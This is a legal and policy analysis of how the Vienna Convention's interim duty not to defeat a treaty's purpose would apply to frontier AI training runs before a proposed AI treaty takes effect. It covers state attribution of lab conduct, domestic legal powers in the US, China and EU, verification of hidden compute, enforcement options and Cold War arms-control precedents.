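Article 18 binds states, but companies train nearly all of the largest AI models, mostly with private money. If a company in a signatory state carried out a training run that defeated the treaty's purpose before it took effect, the other signatories could hold the government responsible only by showing that the company had acted for the state, that the government had a duty to stop the run, or that officials' own actions had breached Article 18.

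### When a company acts for the state

International law's general rules of attribution determine whose conduct counts as a state's. The International Law Commission set them out in 2001 in its articles on state responsibility, which are separate from the Vienna Convention. In principle, private conduct does not count as the state's, even if the person is a citizen or the company is registered there. Four exceptions could matter to an AI laboratory.

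Under Article 4 of that text, a state is responsible for whatever its organs do in an official capacity, even if the activity is commercial. Organs include ministries, parliaments, courts and local councils. The simplest case would be a defence ministry that trained a model on its own chips. A private laboratory is not an organ, even if its government depends heavily on it.

Article 5 covers bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only while they are exercising it. If a railway company has its own police force, the policing counts as the state's conduct but the ticket sales do not. A laboratory that sells a chatbot to the tax office is only a supplier. If a statute let the laboratory test its rivals' models and forbid their release, those decisions would be acts of the state, but the laboratory's own training runs still would not be.

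Government contracts matter most under Article 8, which covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. If a defence department orders a model of a certain size and a company trains it, the training run counts as the state's conduct, even though every engineer works for the company. But a contract for access to a model the company was going to train anyway contains no such instruction.

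Government funding alone does not amount to control. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but did not hold it responsible for their abuses. That would have required proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test of "overall control" in a criminal case against an individual, but this test still required a role in planning and supervising operations. The International Court kept its stricter test in 2007. Under either test, a laboratory could earn half its revenue from the government without its model training counting as the state's conduct.

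State ownership alone does not make a government responsible for a company's actions either. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal declined to hold Iran responsible when a state-owned oil company took over private property, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other cases it found such proof and held Iran responsible. So if a government used its shares in a laboratory to force through a record training run before a treaty took effect, the run would count as the government's own act, but merely holding the shares would not make it responsible.

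Finally, under Article 11, a state can become responsible for private conduct by adopting it afterward. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court did not treat the seizure itself as Iran's act, but it did treat the continued occupation that way once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities had approved it and decided to maintain it. Praise is not enough, so a minister who congratulates a laboratory on its new model does not make the state responsible for the training. A government that took over the finished model as a strategic reserve would come closer, though an accuser would still have to show that it had adopted the training as well as the model.

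An ordinary commercial training run is therefore not the state's conduct, and a typical government contract does not make it so. A run may be the state's conduct if the contract specifies it, but the company might exceed the contract. If the government orders a run of 10^25 FLOP and the company secretly carries out one ten times larger, the state can argue that the company clearly went beyond its instructions.

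### Whether a government must stop a company

A state can break international law by doing nothing. In 1949 the International Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about mines in its waters and did not warn approaching ships. The court also held Iran responsible for failing to protect the American embassy from attack. But in both cases the state already had a duty to act. Article 18 requires a signatory only to "refrain from acts", and it is not obvious that letting a company proceed is an act.

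The argument for applying the duty to private companies starts from the treaty's purpose. Each party to the Scher draft would promise to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from developing superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues argue that avoiding extinction requires coordination among "all relevant companies and governments". A private training run could defeat that purpose as completely as a government one. If Article 18 covered only governments' own runs, it would miss almost every run that could defeat the treaty's purpose, and a government could avoid the duty by leaving the work to a friendly company. There is also some textual support, because the Commission's articles on state responsibility use the phrase "act of a State" to include omissions.

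The promise to prevent private runs is not yet in force. Under the Scher draft, keeping it would require police and intelligence agencies to find the chips and inspectors to check their use. Those steps would amount to performing the treaty, which a signatory is not obliged to do. The word "refrain" also points this way, since a state can refrain from an omission only by taking action. The Harvard project likewise spoke of refraining from "taking action".

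The closest judicial ruling comes from European Union law. Gragl and Fitzmaurice cite *Inter-Environnement Wallonie* (1997), in which the European Court of Justice held that, during the period for turning an EU directive into national law, a member state must not adopt measures that would seriously compromise the directive's result. A state was not at fault for not yet having carried out the directive, because the period was meant to give it time to do so. The interval before ratification has a similar purpose. By analogy, a signatory could wait to pass a law stopping companies from defeating the treaty, as long as it did not pass one that helped them.

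A government might add that it has no legal power to stop the company. That would be a poor excuse if it already had a duty to do so, because a state cannot use its own law to justify breaking an international obligation. The lack of power is a better reason to doubt that the duty exists, since few governments would sign a treaty if signing obliged them to stop private research before their legislatures had given them the power to do so.

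The Council of Europe's AI convention provides little support for a claim that a signatory has breached the duty by failing to regulate private companies. It leaves each party some choice about how to deal with them. The Dutch Treaty Database records, for example, that Ukraine declared when it signed in May 2025 that it would take "other appropriate measures" for private entities that the convention does not cover directly. If parties may choose their own measures, a signatory that has not yet adopted any can hardly have defeated the convention's object and purpose.

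Failing to stop a company is probably not a breach. The strongest case for an exception is when a government knows a training run is about to produce an uncontrollable system, already has the legal power to halt it, and decides not to, because that decision is hard to distinguish from permission. The government might also break a separate rule. The International Court stated in the Albanian case that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights, and this applies whether or not the state has signed a treaty. Training a model does not in itself violate another state's rights, but an AI system that attacked foreign computer networks might.

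### Acts by officials

When a government helps an AI company, the help is itself an act of the state, so no rule about the company's conduct is needed. An accuser would have to show that the help contributed enough to the damage. A sensible test is whether the company could have gone ahead without that help, though no court has applied such a test to Article 18.

| Official act | When it could break the duty | Likely defence |
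|---|---|---|
| Licensing a run or data centre | The project needed the licence, and officials knew it would defeat the treaty | The permit concerned only land, water or power |
| Paying a subsidy | The money was for a particular run that the company could not otherwise afford | The subsidy was open to the whole industry |
| Lending public computers | Officials assigned the machines to the run | Researchers chose their own projects |
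| Buying a model | The contract required a new run, or rewarded finishing before the treaty took effect | The government bought access to an existing model |
| Approving exports | The approval sent chips or chip-making machines to a state that had refused to join | The buyer might still join |

A state is also responsible for the acts of its regional and local organs. If a county in Tennessee approved a power plant for a data centre, the approval would be an act of the United States, even if no federal official knew of it. Such an approval would rarely breach the duty, since a power plant can serve any kind of computing.

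Under this approach, the more closely a signatory regulates its companies, the easier it is to accuse. A government that licenses training runs and approves a dangerous one has acted, while a government with no licensing law has only let the run happen. A cautious government might therefore delay its licensing law until the treaty took effect, although the treaty would work better if the law were ready on the first day.

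Removing a restriction is also an act. Suppose a country already required approval for large training runs, signed the treaty, and then exempted its leading laboratory. Its government could not say it had merely failed to perform the treaty early, because it would have changed the law in the direction the treaty was meant to prevent. The exemption would be much like the measures that the European court ruled out in 1997.

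### What the American government can already do

A government might want to restrain companies before ratification whether or not Article 18 required it. The United States showed how fast it can act under existing law when the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter on 12 June 2026, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably screen users by nationality, according to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026).

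The department later authorised release to specific trusted partners. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and the company said access would return the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. In July, the official in charge of export controls told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

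The order's legal basis was less secure than the result suggests. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export law because it targeted the mere use of a model. Export law has traditionally covered things that move from one country to another. But as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out, customers use frontier models remotely while the models stay on American servers. A Harvard Law Review essay adds that the department itself had said that potential access to controlled information is not a "release" of it. Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear.

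For a signatory, the episode is good evidence that a president could delay a model's release during the interval. It is much weaker evidence that a president could stop training, because a company that trains a model in Texas with American staff and American chips exports nothing. An order could still slow the work. The June letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and a similar letter could bar such employees from an unfinished project, though the company could continue with its remaining staff.

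A government that has taken a company's best models offline within hours also cannot easily claim that it is powerless to stop the next release. If it requires a licence for a model and then grants one, granting the licence is an official act, to which Article 18 could apply.

Congress could give the government clearer powers. Three major proposals in Congress would regulate frontier AI, though none had become law when Transformer described them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closer to a training cap because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start,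 longer than the ten months between New START's signing and its entry into force.

### What a president can promise alone

Without such a law, a president might try to use the signature as authority to restrain companies. The legal scholar Michael Glennon has argued that a president who signs a treaty may infer the authority to avoid defeating it. Bradley (2007), in *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution*, doubts this, because if signature alone creates duties, the president can bind the country without the Senate's consent. In Bradley's view, the power to "unsign" a treaty does not solve this problem, because the president also exercises that power alone. *The President's Unconstitutional Treatymaking* goes further, arguing that presidents act unconstitutionally when they take on interim duties by signing before the Senate consents.

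Presidents make some binding agreements on their own authority. The Supreme Court has upheld several, mainly ones that settled claims against foreign governments or were part of recognising them. But Bradley cites a congressional study which found that only 5.5% of executive agreements between 1946 and 1972 rested solely on the president's constitutional powers. Most of the others had a basis in legislation.

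Bradley accepts that a president, as commander-in-chief, might be able to promise not to test or use certain weapons, at least while in office and if Congress has not ordered otherwise. But a president could not abolish the death penalty by signing a treaty against it, or agree to extradite suspects without a treaty or statute. By this reasoning, a president could probably promise that the armed forces would not train any model above a cap. Promising that no American company would do so is more like promising to end the death penalty, because it concerns people the president does not command.

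The Supreme Court drew a similar line in 1952, when it ruled that President Truman lacked the authority to seize private steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. Justice Jackson's opinion, which Bradley uses as a framework, treats presidential power as strongest when Congress has approved the action. An order to halt a private training run would have strong legal support if a statute allowed it, but weak support if it rested only on the treaty signature.

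Whether the duty reaches private companies matters more for AI than it did for nuclear testing. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright then told foreign ministers that the United States still had obligations as a signatory. Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, replied that the vote had released the country from them. Whoever was right, President Clinton could keep the promise by declining to order a test, because only the government tested nuclear weapons. He could not have kept a similar promise about AI training that way, because private companies train AI without government orders.

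Bradley's solution is to read Article 18 narrowly, so that signing rarely commits presidents to anything beyond their own powers. This is another reason not to read the article as a duty to stop companies, but it is not decisive. Bradley acknowledges that international law might bind the United States even when presidents have exceeded their constitutional powers, although such a duty would have no effect in American courts. Other signatories could then hold the United States to a promise it had no lawful way to keep.

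### The American statute on arms limits

One federal law restricts interim promises more directly. Section 2573(b) of Title 22 of the US Code prohibits action under "this chapter or any other Act" that would oblige the United States to limit its "Armed Forces or armaments" in a militarily significant way. It exempts limits made through the treaty power and limits that Congress authorises by further legislation.

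Whether this covers AI depends first on the meaning of "armaments". The same chapter defines arms control broadly, and the definition in FedLexGraph's *Arms Control and Disarmament* begins with "identification, verification, inspection, limitation". Those words describe much of what inspectors would do with chips under the Scher draft. But the definition concerns the control of armed forces and armaments, and does not define "armament". In ordinary English, neither a chatbot that drafts contracts nor the data centre that runs it is an armament.

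If a cap stopped the Defense Department from training models to guide drones or break into enemy networks, it would be natural to call it a limit on armaments, and probably a significant one. General-purpose models are harder to classify because the same model can draft contracts and find weaknesses in software. A court might look at how the armed forces used such models, or it might leave the question to Congress and the president.

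A president's lawyers would have several ways around the section. They could exempt military models from the interim promise, though rivals would then have less reason to trust the promise. They could make the promise political rather than legally binding, since the section covers only action that would "obligate" the country. Or they could argue that the section does not apply to signing a treaty, because a president does that under the Constitution, not under an Act. That argument fits the text, but it would probably anger senators whose votes the treaty needed. Congress has guarded its role in this area before. A Department of Justice opinion describes a 1996 proposal that would have barred any substantive change to the treaty limiting missile defences except through the treaty power.

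### China and the European Union

China's constitution also separates signing from ratifying. The State Council, the country's cabinet, concludes treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones. The committee is unlikely to refuse a treaty that the Communist Party's leaders have approved. China's legislature would therefore be less likely than the American one to disown a promise of restraint that its government made when signing.

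Of China's published rules, the 2023 measures on generative AI bear most directly on companies. Developers must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. The measures do not apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so China could use them to delay releases but not to stop training runs.

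Chinese authorities can also tell a company to stop, and a company that depends on them for permits and contracts would probably obey. That would make an early promise easier to keep, but it would also tempt other governments to treat everything a Chinese laboratory did as the state's conduct. Under the *Nicaragua* ruling, however, general influence over a company is not effective control of a particular run, and an accuser would need evidence that officials had ordered or directed that run.

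In the European Union, the Council of national ministers authorises the signing of a treaty. It usually needs the European Parliament's consent before the Union can ratify a treaty in a field where the two make law together, as they did with the AI Act. The Council can also decide at signature to apply a treaty provisionally, so the Union has an established procedure for openly taking on early commitments.

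The most important domestic power would come from the AI Act, which lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But the Act does not apply to research and development before a model goes on the market. The Union made the same distinction when it ratified the Council of Europe convention in May 2026. It declared that it would use the Act to apply the convention to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems, and did not mention training.

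A treaty with a training cap would probably need new EU legislation. If the cap also covered military models, the EU could not ratify it alone, because national security is the responsibility of its 27 member states. They would also have to join, each through its own procedure, and some could remain signatories for years after the others had ratified.

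## Can anyone enforce the duty?

Suppose states A and B have signed a treaty like the Scher draft and neither has ratified it. A month after the signing, B's government licenses a training run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 5,000 times the draft's main cap and ten times the largest run on public record. In the fourth month after the signing, A learns of the run and hears a report that the partly trained model can already do the work of AI researchers. A can call the run an act of the state because officials licensed it. If the report is right, A has about as strong a claim under Article 18 as any signatory is likely to get. But the run takes 90 days on 1.3 million H100-equivalents at half utilisation, so A has at most a month before it finishes.

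### What A can see

Once in force, the Scher draft would put inspectors inside B's data centres. A could also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If the treaty's Executive Council called for the inspection, B would have to open the site within 24 hours. The council would have to agree by consensus, and the United States and China would both sit on it, so either could block an inspection of itself. Four months after signature, there are no inspectors unless the negotiators gave an interim body that job, so A has to rely on its own intelligence services.

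B's site draws more than a gigawatt, and A can photograph it from orbit without permission. Smaller sites are harder to recognise, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU*. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 megawatts and either cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and needs no noticeable cooling equipment outside.

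The table compares these signs with the methods that Scher and colleagues rate very useful for checking on another country. It leaves out inspections, which A cannot yet demand.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach the cap at full speed | Signs visible from outside | Very useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Transmission lines, substation, large cooling plant | Satellites, power data, chip sales records, whistleblowers |
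| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Cooling towers or large chillers | The same, plus watching the black market in chips |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Ordinary air-cooled chillers | Sales records, black market, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 117 days | Almost none | Sales records, black market, whistleblowers |

A could not use all of these methods freely. Satellites can show power lines, but A would need help from B's electricity companies to learn how much power a building uses. Sales records may identify a chip's buyer without showing where the chip is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified data centres holding only 15% of the total.

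A hidden run would have to be much smaller than B's, but it could still be far above the cap. About 26,000 H100-equivalents at half utilisation could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap, in 90 days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. The chips may already be available, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The site's electricity use would not necessarily reveal it. The figures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) imply that a site with 26,000 H100-equivalents would need about 34 megawatts, which is less than the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate.

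### What A can know about the run

A can see B's site but can't easily tell what the chips there are computing. Heat and power use show that a data centre is busy, but it may just be answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats finding hidden data centres and accounting for the use of known ones as separate tasks. For known sites, it proposes security features inside the chips that log activity, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. All of these need B's cooperation and more research. Baker and colleagues expect that, without that research, a determined state could get around them.

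A could learn a good deal about whether a site is training AI from a power meter in the right place. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that tracks this rhythm even as it drifts. On simulated data, it caught at least 96% of undisguised runs at sites that claimed to be serving customers, with a false alarm rate of 1%. An operator could disguise a run by making the amount of work in each step vary wildly, which fooled the detector in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the computation needed to train an equally good model by 93% to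 267%.

But the meter must be at the facility and take at least two readings a second, so A would need B's permission or an agent with access to the cables. Even then, the meter would detect only the rhythm, not whether the model was dangerous.

A's best source is therefore someone who works on the training run. Large models need many people, and Scher and colleagues count 199 authors on the DeepSeek-V3 paper and 470 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5. Baker and colleagues note that intelligence work may be feasible without the other state's agreement and that whistleblower programmes need no new technology. The Scher draft would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers, cancel contracts that silence them and oblige the parties to offer them asylum. These provisions would not protect an engineer in B during the interval, but A can offer asylum on its own. The United States did so in the Cold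 War, under a 1949 law that allowed it to admit up to a hundred defectors a year with their families.

An informant may tell A's leaders enough to act on, but A may still be unable to prove its case to anyone else. A cannot publish the engineer's account without exposing the engineer, and other governments cannot easily check what A's spies say. B can reply that the site is serving customers, or that the run is real but the model is harmless.

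### The lack of a court

Under the Scher draft, B would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the Executive Council then found a violation, it could impose extra monitoring, make B give up hardware or call for sanctions. Only parties can use this procedure. The Vienna Convention lets some clauses apply as soon as negotiators adopt a treaty's text, such as those on how states ratify it, but a clause on settling disputes is not normally among them.

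The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented, either for that dispute or in advance. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* lists 74 states that accept the court's jurisdiction in general. China and Russia are not on the list. The United States appears in brackets because it withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it. Britain is on the list, but a declaration applies only between states that have both made one, so Britain could not use its declaration to sue the United States. The Vienna Convention gives the court jurisdiction without such declarations only over disputes about peremptory norms, the few rules that no treaty may override.

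Some other signatories could sue each other. Japan and the Netherlands have both made declarations, so Japan could in principle bring a case if the Dutch government let a company sell chip-making machines to a state that had refused to join the treaty. But many declarations contain exceptions. Canada's current declaration, made in 2023, excludes disputes that the other state did not raise in writing at least six months before suing. If A discovered a Canadian training run in the fourth month after signature, it could not file a case until the tenth. A treaty that entered into force as quickly as New START would already be in force by then.

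### A court that did act

Klabbers's example of a last-minute tariff comes from a case in which a European court struck down a duty imposed before a treaty took effect. On 13 December 1993 the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, became the last party to approve the Agreement on the European Economic Area, which banned customs duties between them and Austria, among other countries. Their approval meant the agreement would enter into force on 1 January 1994. On 20 December, in response to Austrian subsidies, the Communities' Council of ministers imposed a 4.9% duty on a type of car gearbox that only General Motors Austria made. The company, later renamed Opel Austria, sued in March 1994.

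In *Opel Austria GmbH v Council of the European Union* (1997), the Court of First Instance annulled the customs duty. It began from Article 18, which it said codified a customary rule of good faith that bound the Communities. It then turned to a principle of the Communities' own law, that people may rely on expectations an institution has given them good reason to hold. Since the date the trade agreement would take effect was known, a trader could challenge any measure that contradicted rights the agreement would give it from that date. The agreement's ban on customs duties gave such rights because it was precise and unconditional. The court also objected that the Council had knowingly created a duty that would contradict the agreement within days. It did not ask whether a duty on one kind of gearbox would defeat the purpose of an agreement covering much of Europe, which would have been hard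 to show.

The ruling therefore does not contradict Rydberg's statement that no court has found a violation of Article 18 itself. It shows that a domestic or regional court can give the duty effect through its own law, but the circumstances here were very favourable. The Communities had ratified the agreement, everyone knew when it would start, and Opel had a court that could cancel the Council's acts. B, by contrast, has only signed, nobody knows when the treaty will take effect, and A has no such court. A training cap is as precise as a ban on tariffs, but it gives no company a right that a rival's training would infringe. The case also took almost three years. A court can still cancel a tariff after that long and order a refund, but B's model would already have been in use for most of that time.

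The ruling would be more useful against the European Union. If the Union had ratified an AI treaty, knew when it would take effect and then passed a regulation that took away something the treaty promised companies, one of those companies could rely on *Opel Austria*.

### What A can do by itself

A can protest, cancel scientific exchanges or stop selling B chips. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion, and A does not have to prove that B broke any rule. A trade agreement might forbid an export ban, but most have an exception for national security. Export controls would come too late to affect this run, because B already has the chips, but they could make the next run harder. A may also have restricted chip sales already, in which case it can't threaten to start. Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that the United States was restricting sales of high-end AI chips to more than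 a dozen countries.

A would need a legal excuse for stronger measures. Article 18 sets out no consequences for a breach, so A would have to rely on the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. These require a state that has committed a wrong to end it and repair the damage. If the state refuses, an injured state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break its own obligations to the wrongdoer. For example, A might suspend an aviation agreement and refuse landing rights to B's airlines.

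Before doing so, A must call on B to comply, give notice of what it intends to do and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. A may use it only to make B comply and must end it once B does. A may not use force or violate fundamental human rights.

A would probably count as an injured state. The Commission allows every state to which an obligation is owed to claim injury if a breach radically changes the position of all of them, and its commentary gives disarmament treaties as an example. A could demand that B halt the run, or seal or delete the model if the run had finished. But countermeasures are lawful only if B did break the duty. If A took them and a tribunal later decided that the run had not defeated the treaty, A would have broken the law. Few runs would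 clearly amount to a breach, and A's evidence that this one does comes from an informant.

Many people in A would rather match B's run. If the matching run posed no special danger, it would probably be lawful. If it was likely to produce an uncontrollable system, A could not justify it as a countermeasure. A countermeasure excuses only what A does to B, and A also owes its interim duty to the other signatories, who have done nothing wrong. A also could not reverse the result if its own system escaped. The Vienna Convention separately lets parties suspend a treaty after another party's serious breach, but only once the treaty is in force.

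Matching could make sense as policy under a treaty meant to keep rivals level, because it could restore the balance. Under the Scher draft, a second run would only add to the danger.

A can also refuse to ratify, or make its ratification conditional on something B does. This is probably its best option, because it is always lawful and A can do it on suspicion alone. For example, several governments held up the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe until Moscow promised to limit the weapons it had left out of its count. A could similarly withhold ratification until B let foreign experts test the new model and agreed to put it in secure storage. In the United States, 34 senators can block a treaty, and they can act on a newspaper report that would not satisfy a court.

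The threat works only if B wants the treaty. If B signed to look cooperative and hoped that another state's legislature would reject the text, A's refusal would give B what it wanted. It would also deprive the other signatories of A's participation, even though they did nothing wrong.

Scher and colleagues cite two precedents for the cyberattacks and military strikes that their draft would authorise: the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. States were willing to carry out these attacks, but that does not show they were lawful. During the interval, B has not accepted even the limits that the draft places on such action. Under the United Nations Charter, A would need either authorisation from the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, or a claim of self-defence.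 Self-defence requires an armed attack, and few governments would accept that training a model is one.

### How B can leave

While A considers all this, B can send a letter saying that it no longer intends to ratify. The letter ends B's duty from then on, so B can finish the last weeks of the run without breaching Article 18. If B had sent it before the run started, A would have had no claim under the article. Even a court that enforced the duty perfectly therefore could not stop B from training the model, and could only make B choose between the run and its place among the signatories.

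How much B loses by that choice depends on the treaty. The Scher draft's penalties for outsiders, such as the refusal to sell them AI chips, begin only once the treaty is in force. If that requires B's ratification, the letter may prevent it from ever happening. B would lose its influence over later caps and inspection rules, and could hardly complain if A then trained a larger model. Some of these losses would be temporary, because Article 18 does not prevent B from ratifying later.

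B would more likely send no letter. As long as the meaning of "defeat" is in dispute, it can remain a signatory, deny that the run was a breach and keep the model.

### How much reputation can do

Finke assumes that the parties to an AI treaty would be unable to shut down each other's AI development. He argues that great powers' main reason to comply would then be to protect their reputations, since other states may trade less with a state that breaks its word and trust it less in the next negotiation. But he acknowledges that a good reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, and nobody knows whether they will. A government that expects its model to make it far stronger than its neighbours has less reason to care about their opinion, and it also has the most to gain from the training run.

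Finke has in mind a treaty already in force, with a cap that a state has either exceeded or not. Between signature and entry into force, other governments would have to believe A's informant and accept A's interpretation of Article 18. B's allies could reasonably reject both. B would lose standing mainly with countries that already distrusted it, where it had the least to lose. Lying would probably damage its reputation more. If B had told other signatories that the data centre was a warehouse, they would not need to interpret Article 18 to see that it had lied.

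Critics of unenforced rules would say that such a duty restrains only scrupulous states. If A's lawyers advise their government to hold back while B's lawyers find an interpretation that allows the run, A would have fallen behind by the time the treaty takes effect. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about AI agreements in general, arguing that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage.

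Weak enforcement is a serious objection to a broad duty. If signatories had to observe the training cap from the day they signed, those that took the law seriously would stop work on their best models while the others carried on. Under a narrow duty, a state that obeys gives up little beyond deception and the few training runs and releases that would ruin the treaty, most of which a cautious government would avoid anyway. Because it requires so little, the narrow duty is fairly safe to obey even when others do not, but it also changes little about what careful governments do. A government willing to take the risk can still breach it, then deny the breach or leave the treaty.

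## How earlier agreements wrote restraint before ratification

Governments that wanted restraint between signature and ratification have generally written down what each side would do rather than rely on Article 18 of the Vienna Convention. They usually used either a standstill or provisional application. A standstill is a promise not to do anything the treaty would prohibit while waiting for it to enter into force. Provisional application, under Article 25, gives all or part of the treaty legal effect early. Most of the instructive cases come from arms control, where each side worried about what the other could build during a long ratification debate.

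### The standstill of May 1972

In the spring of 1972, American and Soviet negotiators were finishing two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, together known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as a "holding action" that gave negotiators time to work on a fuller treaty. Both agreements needed approval at home before taking effect.

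The Soviet and American delegations agreed to the standstill in a short exchange, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972). On 6 May the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, offered to observe the obligations of both agreements from the date of signature. The Americans agreed in principle on 20 May, on the understanding that until ratification neither side would do anything the agreements would prohibit once in force. This understanding would lapse if either signatory gave notice that it did not intend to ratify. The Soviet delegation accepted these terms.

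The American wording was narrower than the Soviet offer to observe all the obligations. The Soviet version could have included positive duties, such as dismantling old launchers to make room for new ones, and the two sides would have had to agree when each duty fell due. A promise not to do anything the agreement prohibited needed no timetable. It also avoided the main difficulty with Article 18, because nobody had to decide whether one more missile silo would defeat the purpose of SALT I, only whether the text prohibited it.

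The text also set cut-off dates that reduced the advantage of rushing construction. It limited submarine launchers to the number operational or under construction on the day of signature, plus replacements for older launchers, so starting extra submarines in August would not have raised a government's limit. The cut-off for starting new silos was 1 July 1972, whether or not anyone had ratified by then, and work already under way at signature could continue. Either side could therefore have started new silos in the five weeks after signing without breaking the promise.

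The delegations recorded the exchange outside both treaties as a "common understanding", less formal than the agreed statements that their leaders initialled. Each side checked the other with its own satellites and other equipment, called national technical means. The Interim Agreement would prohibit interfering with these or deliberately hiding weapons from them, so the standstill prohibited that too. The agreement's consultative commission did not exist yet, and the two sides arranged to raise complaints through their negotiating teams or diplomats.

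The standstill lasted 130 days without serious dispute, until both agreements entered into force on 3 October. Within days of the signing, the US Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, stopped work on a missile defence site in Montana that the ABM Treaty would not have allowed. But this was an easy test of restraint. Both governments expected approval, and the Senate backed the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2. The promise also mostly preserved what each side already had, including a Soviet advantage in launcher numbers.

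### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, but the limit was not to take effect until 31 March 1976. The United States used the delay to conduct at least half a dozen tests above the limit in the first three months of 1976.

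Neither side had ratified when the date came, but each announced separately that it would respect the limit. These declarations governed the largest nuclear tests for 14 years and eight months, until the treaty entered into force in December 1990. The two governments also understood that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations, because designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly.

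The declarations brought the limit into effect but not the treaty's means of checking it. Under the treaty's protocol, the two sides would exchange geological data about their test sites and the yields of some past tests only when they exchanged ratifications. Until then, each side had to estimate the other's yields from seismic waves, and an early estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

The American finding of a "likely violation" in 1984 depended on such estimates. American seismologists had learned to convert shock waves into kilotons at their site in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The rock beneath the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, transmits it better, so a Soviet test looked larger than an American one of the same size. The CIA lowered its estimates in 1986. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress,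 concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. Later that year each country let the other measure one of its tests on site, and in 1990 they signed a new protocol with much stronger verification, which cleared the way for ratification.

The Soviet Union therefore probably kept its promise, but the American government publicly doubted it for years. If the two sides had exchanged the geological data in 1976, when they promised to respect the limit, they could have settled much of this argument a decade earlier.

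### SALT II and the policy of no undercutting

President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate, and the Senate never voted. Each government still said it would respect the treaty's terms as long as the other did. President Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but in 1982 he promised not to undercut existing arms agreements if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. By then the United States did not intend to ratify the treaty, so its restraint rested only on a political promise.

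That promise was more effective at preventing increases than at producing reductions. SALT II would have required each side to cut its long-range missile launchers and bombers to 2,250 by the end of 1981. The Soviet Union had declared 2,504 at signature and would have had to remove about 250, but did not, because the treaty was not in force. American officials came to treat 2,504 as the Soviet ceiling, and later accused Moscow of slightly exceeding it. Some retirements took place under the treaties' other limits. In 1985 the United States dismantled the missile tubes of an old submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*, because a new submarine would otherwise have put the country over a limit on missiles with several warheads.

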